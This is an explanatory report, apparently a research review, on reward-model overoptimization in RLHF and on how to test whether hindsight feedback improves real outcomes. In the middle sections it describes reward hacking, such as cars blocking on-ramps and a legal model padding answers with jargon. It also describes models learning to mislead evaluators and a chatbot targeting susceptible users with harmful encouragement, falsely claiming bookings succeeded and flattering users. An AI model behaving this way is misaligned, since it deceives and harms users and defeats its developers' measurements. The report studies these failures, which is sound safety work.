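If ratings and benefit are jointly normally distributed, any positive correlation between them means that selecting highly rated answers helps on average, although a weak correlation helps only a little. The chosen answer is usually somewhat worse than its rating suggests, because selection also favors errors that inflate ratings, but more selection never lowers the expected benefit. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove a version of this for a score that equals the true value plus independent, normally distributed noise. They reason that if the true value falls as the score rises, the errors must be of some other kind.

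### Errors with heavy tails

Errors have a heavy tail if extreme values are much more common than under a bell curve. If two people have a very large combined height, usually both are tall, but if two people have enormous combined wealth, usually one of them is extremely rich, because wealth has a heavy tail and height doesn't. Similarly, if errors have heavier tails than benefit, an enormous score is most likely due to an enormous error.

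*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines how selecting answers by score affects their average benefit. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. The paper treats the score as benefit plus an error that is independent of benefit, and keeps only answers that score above a threshold. If the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than benefit, the average benefit of these answers returns to the average for all answers as the threshold rises. If the error's tail is light enough and benefit has no upper limit, their average benefit grows without limit.

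Kwa and colleagues also examine the usual safeguard, a penalty for straying too far from the original model. RLHF normally measures this distance with the KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to the same answers. They prove that with heavy-tailed errors, a model can stay arbitrarily close to the original and provide no more benefit, yet have an arbitrarily high average score. It can do this by very occasionally giving answers with enormous scores. This part of the proof doesn't require independent errors, but it shows only that such models exist, and training may not find them.

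A five-star rating can't have a heavy tail because it stops at five, but a preference model's scores usually have no upper limit. Kwa and colleagues tested two open preference models and found scores consistent with light tails. They suspect that failures in practice occur because errors depend on benefit, as in the example with three types of answer, where the worst answer has the largest error.

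One of their counterexamples shows that light-tailed errors averaging zero at every level of benefit aren't enough either. Benefit follows a bell curve, and large errors occur only for answers within one standard deviation of the average. Very high scores then come almost entirely from these middling answers, so selection can't find the outstanding ones. (They state that average benefit falls back to 0 in the limit. It actually approaches 1, the top of the range where errors occur, but it still stops growing.)

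Other theoretical work reaches similar conclusions. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that the problem is very weak when errors are normally distributed. When the errors have thicker tails, the measure and the goal can become negatively correlated among the selected cases, and safely choosing the top 1 percent can require an overall correlation of 0.99995. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption that errors are independent of the goal and shows that the result depends heavily on how the two are related. In one of its cases, large errors occur with low values of the goal, so optimizing the measure becomes harmful instead of merely useless.

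### Answers the original model hardly ever gave

Best-of-n sampling picks from n answers given by the original model, so it makes no answer more than n times as likely as before. With n = 32, an answer that appeared once in a million times now appears at most 32 times in a million. Reinforcement learning has no such limit. It changes the model step by step, so an answer too rare to show up in any test before training can become the most common one.

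Gao and colleagues give answer length as an example. If longer answers were better throughout the original sample, a preference model may learn that longer is always better. Training then produces answers far longer than any in the sample, where the extra length no longer helps. The preference model scored the original answers correctly, but it overrates these longer ones.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, build their definition of the problem on this change. They call a reward a correlated proxy if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward on the behavior of an original model. Reward hacking occurs if optimizing the proxy leaves the true reward lower than the original model's. They prove a lower limit on the result, which for single answers and in this report's terms is:

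gain in benefit ≥ (1/r) × (gain in rating − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

Both gains are measured in standard deviations of the old model's answers. χ², the chi-squared divergence, is 0 if the new model answers exactly like the old one, and it grows quickly if the new model often gives answers that used to be rare. The proof requires that the old model had some chance of giving every answer the new one gives.

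With the three types of answer, the formula guarantees a gain of at least 0.42 at n = 4, where the actual gain is 0.59. At n = 16 the guaranteed minimum is −0.04, almost exactly the actual result, so the formula stops guaranteeing a gain at about the point where selection stops helping. The match won't always be this close. A negative minimum means that the correlation no longer rules out harm from training, not that harm occurred.

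Laidlaw and colleagues tested the idea in five simulated settings. In one, a program controlled some of the cars on a highway and was trained to increase average speed, a proxy for short journeys. In ordinary traffic, higher average speed was correlated with shorter journeys. But the program learned to block the on-ramps with its cars, which kept highway traffic fast while other drivers waited indefinitely. In all five settings, the proxy correlated with the true reward at first, but training on it without restraint reduced the true reward.

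In one RLHF experiment, a large preference model provided the true reward and a smaller one provided the proxy. The true reward fell from 16.37 to 9.16 without a penalty for moving away from the original model, but rose to 16.81 with the usual KL penalty and 16.94 with one based on χ². Using either penalty made much more difference than choosing between them. No people rated the answers, so this result concerns only how well one model stands in for another.

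### Measuring the rise and fall

Gao and colleagues had already used this design to measure how the true score changes with optimization pressure. A preference model with 6 billion parameters stood in for the people. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller preference models on most of those labels. They then optimized an assistant against the smaller models' scores and used the large model to score the resulting answers. The approval measure and the outcome measure were therefore both model scores of the same answers.

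The true score rose and then fell. For best-of-n sampling, it followed this formula:

gain in true score = d × (α − β × d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, which for best-of-n sampling is ln n − (n − 1)/n. α describes how well the smaller model guides selection at first, and β how quickly it stops doing so. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using results up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted results up to n = 60,000. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve whose formula includes a logarithm.

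Larger preference models and more comparisons delayed the fall. A larger assistant gained less from training but reached its peak at almost the same distance. A KL penalty had about the same effect as stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on the settings.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), a successor study with newer models, varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000. The highest achievable gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of that number. If that rule held exactly, going from a thousand to a million comparisons would raise it by only about 41 percent. The researchers conclude that developers should allow more optimization when they have more data, but only in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of data.

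Both experiments measure how well a preference model learned from its labels, which came from the same score used as the truth. Buyers who like a false promise about a television would give wrong labels, and collecting a million more such labels would teach the preference model the same mistake more precisely. Gao and colleagues call this gap between labels and what people actually want the main limitation of their work.

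Later experiments have found similar declines with outcomes that can be checked. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), accuracy on school mathematics problems first rose and then fell as ordinary best-of-n sampling chose from more answers. Lowering the scores of unfamiliar answers prevented the fall. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), the reward of a model trained for legal reasoning rose from −0.35 to −0.34 and then −0.09 over three early checkpoints, while its accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50 to 44 and then 33 percent. By the end of training, the model wrote longer answers with more citations and legal jargon, which is worrying because lay people often have only such features to judge an answer by.

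The true score can rise and then fall during optimization, but *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* describes analyses in which it can also improve steadily, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, depending on the errors. A developer therefore can't assume that a little optimization is safe, or that a lot is harmful, without measuring the effect.

*CharacterFlywheel* reports a failure of this kind in a commercial product. In a small study, predicted thumbs-up ratings correlated highly with the company's preference model and gave similar results when comparing versions of the chatbot. Yet the team found them unsuitable as a direct reward for reinforcement learning. Users often left clarifying questions unrated and rated the final answer instead, so the predictions favored long answers over questions. Users also tended to give a thumbs up when exchanging thanks and compliments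 at the end of a conversation, so the predictions rewarded flattery. The team kept the predictions as one of several scores for choosing among answers, which exploits their errors less than using them as a direct reward would.

### Evaluators who accepted more wrong answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training could fool people, not just preference models. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer about a long text, or ten minutes to judge a program. The study measured approval by whether evaluators judged the answer correct, and the outcome by whether untimed experts or a full set of tests found it correct. Both measures covered the same answers, but the study didn't follow what happened to anyone who relied on those answers.

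After RLHF, the share of answers that evaluators approved rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, although the answers were correct hardly more often. The share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41 to 65 percent in one version of the reading task and from 30 to 48 percent in programming.

The programming reward shows how a flawed reward can agree well with evaluators before training. A program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests. The reward's correlation with evaluators' verdicts was 0.59, nearly as high as the 0.63 between evaluators. But a program earned nothing more for passing the harder tests, so the reward gave the model no incentive to write programs that would pass them.

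These results now look doubtful. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found major bugs in the code that they think made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no support for the original claims. They don't dispute that training on human feedback gives a model an incentive to mislead people, and Carroll had co-led an earlier study of that problem. But the figures from Wen and colleagues should not be used to estimate how much ordinary RLHF misleads evaluators.

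### A small group of susceptible users

In that earlier study, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B on thumbs ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist about a temptation, such as taking drugs. Most rated responsible advice well, but some gave a thumbs up when the chatbot encouraged them to give in.

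Even when only 2 percent of users were susceptible in this way, the chatbot learned to recognize them from what they revealed about themselves. It encouraged their harmful plans and gave everyone else appropriate advice. This would hardly lower the average benefit, which falls from 1 to 0.96 if appropriate advice is worth +1 and harmful encouragement −1.

Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity didn't detect the change either, because few of their questions came from people who resembled the susceptible users. Williams and colleagues also used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in a test where the chatbot couldn't complete a booking, it stopped falsely claiming that the booking had succeeded and began steering users away from making one.

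Paid labelers are less exposed to this kind of targeting. A model usually has no information about the labeler who will judge it, so it can only learn what works on labelers in general. A user reveals much more about themselves over a conversation, and personalization lets the assistant use those details.

The researchers simulated the users and their ratings, and used language models to judge most of the harm. They also wrote gullibility or independence into users' backgrounds, which made the two groups easier to tell apart, although they report that the result held without explicitly describing users as gullible. The study shows that training can produce targeted harm if a few people reward it, but it doesn't show how many real users would do so.

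### What to measure instead

Developers should measure agreement within a request by comparing the benefit of several answers to the same question. This is easy for factual questions, because a checker can grade every answer. For advice that someone has to follow, each person can try only one answer, so researchers have to randomize which answer each person gets.

The requests used to test a preference model should also resemble those used in training. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a standard test for preference models, reports that its scores correlate highly with how well the models work in use. But *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) found that accuracy on that test poorly predicted which preference model produced the better assistant, and even correlated negatively with the result. Accuracy on the training requests was a better predictor, especially when the researchers accounted for how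 harmful each kind of ranking error was.

Even on the right requests, ratings can agree well with benefit across all answers but poorly among the highest-rated ones. In the example with three types of answer, the correlation is 0.78 overall but −1 among answers rated 4 or 5. A developer who checks 100 random answers should expect to find about two false ones and has a 13 percent chance of finding none. If the developer instead checks the 20 highest-rated of 1,000 answers, nearly all of them will be false. The same number of checks is far more informative when the developer chooses answers that training will favor.

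Developers also need to break down results by subgroup, with enough people in each. A random sample of 1,000 users would include only about 20 from a group that makes up 2 percent of users, so developers have to recruit more people who are lonely, in crisis or unusually trusting. Developers won't know every relevant group in advance. Williams and colleagues recommend inspecting flagged answers to the actual training requests, and it also helps to look for what the users with the worst outcomes have in common.

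Finally, developers should measure benefit at several strengths of optimization. For best-of-n sampling, they can rate and check one large pool of answers per request, then use that pool to calculate the average result for every smaller n, as Gao and colleagues did. In the three-type example, developers who tested only n = 4 would think that selecting by rating works well and would miss the decline that tests at 4, 16 and 100 would reveal.

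Reinforcement learning needs separate tests because the trained assistant may give answers that don't appear in any pool sampled from the original model. Developers can save versions of the assistant during training and measure the benefit of each version's new answers. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning moves much further from the original model than best-of-n does for the same improvement, so KL divergence is a poor way to match these versions with best-of-n results. The two methods looked more alike when the researchers compared them at the same preference-model score.

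## What would show that hindsight feedback improves real outcomes

When immediate ratings mislead training, feedback given after the outcome looks like the obvious remedy. But people who say that it works could mean any of four things, each of which needs stronger evidence than the one above it:

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| People rate advice differently once they know the outcome | The same people rate the same advice before and after, while a comparison group rates it twice without learning anything new |
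| Training on hindsight ratings improves simulated outcomes | Two matched models, scored by a simulator that took no part in their training |
| It improves outcomes for people in a laboratory task | Random assignment of people to the models, many different scenarios and a measured result |
| It improves outcomes in ordinary life | Random assignment of people with problems of their own, and a follow-up after they have lived with the result |

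The comparison group in the top row matters because answering the same questions twice can itself change a rating. One of the eight people in the study by Gebreegziabher and colleagues said the repeated surveys had made them more aware of how readily chatbots affirm their users, and that they now took such feedback less seriously. This could lower ratings even if users learned nothing about how the advice turned out. In the shopping study by Liang and colleagues, users of the hindsight-trained assistant also rated it twice, and their average rating hardly changed, so repetition alone probably didn't cause the large drop among users of the other assistant.

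Liang and colleagues also found gains in simulation and with human shoppers. However, the same language model played the buyer in training and in testing, and the human study used only ten scenarios and pretend purchases. No published trial appears to have tested a hindsight-trained assistant in ordinary life. Real buyers can read reviews, ask a friend or ignore the assistant, all of which reduce how much difference a more honest assistant can make.

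### A decisive trial

Advice on mobile phone contracts would be a good subject for such a trial, because the stakes are modest and the bills show how the choice turned out.

The researchers would start with one model and a large set of conversations in which customers see two answers and then pick a contract. Customers would say which answer was better right away, and again after three months of bills. The researchers would keep only the conversations with both judgments, then train one copy of the model on the early judgments and another on the late ones, with the same algorithm and amount of computation. Otherwise, they might credit hindsight with a gain that came from more data, longer training or the kind of customer who answers a survey three months later. Some customers will repeat their first judgment out of habit, so this design may understate the benefit of hindsight feedback.

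Two copies of a model trained on identical data can behave differently because they saw the examples in a different order. The researchers should train several copies with each method, or they could mistake a lucky run for a better method. They should also compare the copies at several strengths of optimization, since a gain at one strength can disappear at another.

The trial should also include the original model, without any training on ratings. In the human shopping study, the hindsight-trained assistant did better than the one trained on immediate ratings, but nobody used the original model, so hindsight training may have improved the first assistant or immediate ratings may have made the second worse. If the original model does as well as the hindsight-trained one, developers should stop training on immediate ratings, but they have no reason to collect hindsight ratings.

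A further assistant, trained on experts' ratings or simply to state facts correctly, would show whether a cheaper method does just as well.

Hindsight raters judge later than immediate raters and know more. In the shopping experiment, the product data already contained what buyers learned after the sale, so the benefit might come from the extra information rather than from hindsight itself. To separate the two, the researchers should train another assistant on immediate ratings from people who can see the full price list and terms of each contract. If it does as well as the hindsight-trained one, developers can pay for fact-checking instead of waiting for hindsight ratings. Hindsight might still add something, because a price list can't show that a customer will use twice as much data as they guessed.

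The researchers then randomly assign new customers to the assistants without telling them which one they have. If customers chose for themselves, the best bargain hunters might all pick the same assistant and make it look better than it is. If customers knew they had the improved version, they might trust it more.

Before the trial starts, the researchers publish the main outcome and when they will measure it. If they measured 20 unrelated outcomes, they would have a 64 percent chance of finding at least one significant difference even if the assistants were equally good. Here the main outcome could be the cost of the cheapest contract that would have covered the customer's actual use over six months, divided by what the customer paid.

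The researchers should calculate that figure from the bills, without using the training ratings or any simulator. An assistant trained to get high scores from a particular scorer will usually get them, and the researchers could mistake those scores for a benefit to customers.

Finally, they follow up everyone, including customers who ignored the advice or gave up on the assistant. In a made-up case, 80 of 100 users of each assistant end up with a contract that scores 0.9 and 20 with one that scores 0.5, for an average of 0.82. If the 20 users with the worse contracts from one assistant stop responding, its measured average rises to 0.9, although the assistant is no better. The personal advice trial by Luettgau and colleagues showed that high follow-up is possible even with large samples.

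### How many people and how many situations

The power of a trial is its chance of detecting a difference that really exists. For 80 percent power with the usual 5 percent significance threshold, the rule is:

people per group ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d² ≈ 16 ÷ d²

The 1.96 comes from the significance threshold and the 0.84 from the desired power. Detecting a d of 0.2 takes 400 people per group, and detecting 0.1 takes 1,600. With the five kinds of assistant described above, the study needs 2,000 or 8,000 people in total, plus extra to make up for dropouts.

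The trial would probably need many more than the 26 people per group that would be enough to detect the difference in utility in the shopping result (d = 0.79). Those shoppers had one absolute requirement and no other source of information, so effects in ordinary life are likely to be much smaller.

Measuring the outcome before the trial as well as after it can reduce the number of participants needed. If the two measurements have a correlation of r, adjusting for the earlier one cuts the required sample to about 1 − r² of its original size. With a correlation of 0.9, a trial that needed 1,600 people per group would need about 300. But a score that stable may also barely respond to better advice.

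More participants can't make up for too few scenarios. An assistant might help a lot with televisions and not at all with dishwashers, and a thousand more people asking about televisions won't reveal that. If τ is how much the true effect typically varies between scenarios, in the same units as d, then with n people per group and K scenarios:

margin of error ≈ 1.96 × √(2/n + τ²/K)

More people shrink only the first term under the root. With τ at 0.3, the results are:

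| People per group | Scenarios | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 10 | ±0.23 |
| 40,000 | 10 | ±0.19 |
| 400 | 200 | ±0.14 |
| 1,600 | 200 | ±0.08 |

A study with ten scenarios would fail to detect a true effect of 0.2 nearly half the time, even with 40,000 people per group. The phone contract trial avoids this problem because every customer brings a different situation, but it doesn't show whether the result would hold for insurance or medical advice.

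### A writing assistant rewarded for the rest of the conversation

Several teams have trained systems on later results, though not on hindsight ratings from people. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, rewarded a model for the estimated effect of each reply on the rest of the conversation. A second language model played the user and continued the conversation for a few turns, and the reward was the average over these simulated continuations of:

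reward = task success − length penalty + interactivity

Task success compares the final product with a reference, such as a correct solution to a mathematics problem. A third language model judged interactivity.

In one example, a user wants a function that splits a text file into words. The original model writes code immediately, wrongly assuming that the user wants to remove common words. CollabLLM first asks what the user needs. The code scores higher on the helpfulness of the immediate reply, but the question gets a higher look-ahead reward because the answer leads to code that works.

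Wu and colleagues also trained versions on the same kind of reward without any look-ahead. The two sets of versions differ in little besides how far ahead the reward extends, which is close to the comparison a decisive trial needs. In a document-editing task, training with look-ahead led to better documents with less text to read. But the users were simulated, so the result supports only a claim about simulated outcomes. The measures also resembled the ones in the reward, and simulating continuations took extra computation.

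In the human study, 201 people wrote a blog post, story or personal statement with CollabLLM, the original model, or the original model with instructions to ask questions. Those with CollabLLM spent 10.4 percent less time than those with the original model and 15.6 percent less than those whose model was told to ask questions. They rated their documents 8.5 out of 10 on average. Time is a real outcome, but the writers' ratings of their own documents are immediate approval, and the study reports no independent grading. The study didn't include the versions trained without look-ahead, so it can't show that longer-run rewards serve people better than immediate ones. With about 67 people per assistant, it could reliably detect only differences of about half a standard deviation or more.

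CollabLLM's training only partly carried over to a new task. After training on programming, the model asked for clarification on 53 percent of ambiguous questions about a text, compared with 16 percent for the original model. But it also asked for clarification on 28 percent of clear questions, up from 10 percent.

### A tutor trained on predicted answers

Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, trained a mathematics tutor partly on predictions of whether a student would answer its next question correctly. A student model made the prediction, GPT-4o graded the quality of the teaching, and each counted for half of the score:

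score = 0.5 × predicted chance of a correct answer + 0.5 × teaching quality

After training, the average predicted chance of a correct answer was 65 percent, compared with 49 percent for GPT-4o as a tutor and 45 percent for the human tutors in the data.

These figures come from the same student model that supplied the training signal, not from real learning outcomes. Even in the original dialogues, GPT-3.5 played the students. Scarlatos and colleagues call the absence of real students their most significant limitation. They did ask two university students to rank the tutors' replies by how likely each was to lead to a correct answer. On average the two preferred the trained tutor, but their rankings barely agreed with each other (0.06 on a scale from −1 to 1), and their agreement with the student model was hardly better.

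Using real students would not fully solve the problem if success were still judged by their next answer. In one example, a student must find the profit on strawberries that cost $50 a dozen and sell for $30 per half dozen. GPT-4o told the student the profit on half a dozen and asked for the total, which had a predicted success rate of 59 percent. The trained tutor asked what $50 divided by 2 is, which had a predicted rate of 84 percent. An easier question raises the chance of a correct answer whether or not the student learns anything, though breaking a problem into smaller steps can also be good teaching. A test some weeks later, without the tutor, would show whether the student had learned.

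Such tests are rare. In *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026) reviewed research on tutors built from language models and found many evaluations of teaching quality but much less evidence that people learned. They found especially little evidence on whether students could still remember what they had learned later or apply it elsewhere.

### Field trials with real outcomes

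The strongest recent trial of a system that optimizes for later results took place in ten Taipei high schools in 2025. Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, randomly assigned students on a five-month Python course to one of two sequences of practice problems. One ran from easy to hard within each module. For the other, an algorithm estimated each student's level from their code and their chats with an AI tutor, simulated many possible sequences, and chose the next problem from the sequence with the best predicted performance. Both groups had the same lessons and AI tutor.

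Chung and colleagues, who had registered their plans in advance, used a written exam as the main outcome. Students took it without devices, and outside graders marked it. Those with the adaptive sequence scored 0.16 standard deviations higher (interval 0.01 to 0.30). The analysis covered 770 of the 1,047 participants. It excluded dropouts, students flagged for cheating and some others, but dropout did not differ significantly between the groups.

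By the sample-size rule, detecting an effect of 0.15 takes about 710 students per group. This trial had about 385, so its power was only about 55 percent, and trials with low power tend to overestimate the effects they detect. The adaptive sequence also led students to practice longer, which statistically accounts for nearly the whole gain, so anything else that kept them practicing might have worked just as well.

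This is good evidence that a system can improve a real result months later by optimizing a prediction of it. But the algorithm chose problems and did not train the chatbot's replies. The trial also had no version that chose problems by students' immediate ratings, so it can't show that later feedback is better than early feedback.

*A Personalized Exercise Assistant using Reinforcement Learning (PEARL)* (Lee, Hegde and colleagues, 2025) compared a learning algorithm with simpler ways of choosing messages that encourage exercise. The study randomly assigned 13,463 Fitbit users to four groups. One group got no messages. The other three got messages chosen at random, by fixed rules based on a survey, or by the learning algorithm, which had daily steps as its target. After one month, people in the algorithm group had increased their daily steps by 296 more than people who got no messages, 218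 more than the random group and 238 more than the fixed-rule group. All three differences were statistically significant.

The main outcome, though, was the change after two months. By then the lead over people without messages was 210 steps, still significant, but the leads over the random and fixed-rule groups had shrunk to 147 and 135 steps and were not significant. If Lee and colleagues had been free to choose the month after seeing the results, they could have reported a clear lead over every comparison group.

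The second month's results may still understate the evidence for the algorithm's advantage. The published standard errors match a calculation that treats each person's steps before and during the study as unrelated, although people who walk a lot in one month usually walk a lot in the next. If the correlation were 0.5, the lead of 147 steps would be about 2.5 standard errors from zero instead of 1.8. Missing data add uncertainty in either direction. The analysis included only 57 percent of participants, partly because it required enough step data in every month, and the share was lower in the group without messages than in the algorithm group.

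| System | Optimized for | Approval measure | Real outcome | Same people? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing assistant | Simulated rest of the conversation | Ratings of the document and the interaction | Time spent | Yes |
| Mathematics tutor | Predicted next answer and teaching quality | None from students | None | Not applicable |
| Python practice | Predicted performance | None among the main results | Exam without AI | Not applicable |
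| Exercise messages | Daily steps | None among the main results | Daily steps | Not applicable |

### Results that would count against hindsight feedback

An assistant trained on hindsight feedback might do better than one trained on immediate ratings but no better than one trained to be truthful. Hindsight feedback would then be a needlessly laborious way to teach honesty, at least where the relevant facts are available when the assistant answers. To justify using it, researchers would have to show that it improves advice when those facts aren't available, such as advice on whether to move to another city.

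Gains might also vanish in new domains. If training on phone contracts improves advice on phone contracts but not on insurance, the assistant has learned about contracts rather than how to give advice that turns out well. Developers would then need outcomes from every field in which people use the assistant, including those where outcomes take years to appear. Liang and colleagues found better scores on general tests for made-up content after training on shopping alone, but those tests don't measure whether anyone makes better decisions.

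It would be more worrying if customers rated the hindsight-trained assistant higher after six months but paid no less for their contracts. Training would then have made them happier with their choices without improving the choices. Rewarding a system for later results may even give it an incentive to influence those results, for example by talking customers out of calling abroad so that a cheap contract looks like the right one.

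A trial that finds no significant difference is evidence against hindsight feedback only if the trial was large enough. With 60 people per group, the margin of error is about ±0.36, so a trial that measured a difference of zero could still have missed a useful gain. With 1,600 per group and enough scenarios, the margin is about ±0.07, so a measured difference of zero would rule out a gain as small as 0.1.
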